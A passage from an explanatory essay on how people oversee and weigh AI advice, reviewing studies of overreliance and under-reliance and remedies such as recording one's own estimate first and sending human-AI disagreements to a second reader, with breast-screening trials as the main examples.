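Those doctors were judging a serious disease with a tool designed for it, whereas Yaniv's students were guessing dates with a stranger's help. People may take good advice more seriously when the stakes are high, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Right, No Matter Why* cites evidence that an algorithm's reputation affects trust more when stakes are high, which could make people either more careful or more deferential.

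The effect of expertise depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

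An overseer can therefore trust an AI too little on average and still accept many of its errors. Raising or lowering trust in all its claims would fix one problem and worsen the other. Overseers need help telling the AI's good claims from its bad ones.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Recording one's own estimate first.** Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people disliked the ones that worked best. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with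 it. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found no sign that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality.

So recording an estimate first may make people more independent without making them more accurate. It still helps a company track the AI's record on disagreements.

Kovach and colleagues told half their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and gave them its separate accuracy rates for people over 21 and for people under 21. These participants revised their estimates much as the others did, perhaps partly because the information barely changed what they believed about the AI. Afterwards they estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% for the other half.

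Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers. People relied more on better advisers but still gave their own judgement too much weight, even when told about their own and the adviser's abilities. This hurt their performance most when they had the best advisers.

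Experience with an adviser seems to teach people more than a single statistic does. Pálfi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who worked with a poor adviser gave its advice a weight of 0.26, while those who worked with a good one gave it 0.52. An engineer who sees the result of every excavation might learn the same way, but contrarian claims are rare, so it may take years to see enough of them.

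**Sending disagreements to another reader** is the remedy with the most encouraging evidence from real work. In Hungarian breast-screening clinics, Annie Ng and colleagues (2023) used an AI to flag some mammograms that two radiologists had already passed as normal. A third radiologist, who could check the AI's claim within minutes, then reread them. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened, with at most 0.23% of women recalled unnecessarily. The clinics had to reread 7–11% of cases, which added 4–6% to the total reading work.

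The extra reader may have the same bias as the first. In a Swedish screening trial that Karin Dembrower and colleagues analysed in 2025, radiologists met to discuss every mammogram that either an AI or a radiologist had flagged. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of the radiologist. The panel therefore found about ten cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags and five per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist. These figures suggest that it held AI-only flags to a higher standard, though they don't prove that it should have recalled many more of those women, because it may have picked out the most obvious cases.

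*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can be responsible for oversight without having the power to prevent harm. A water company's second engineer therefore needs time to examine the evidence and the authority to order a dig. The company could also hide whether an alarm came from the AI or a colleague until the engineer has written down an estimate.
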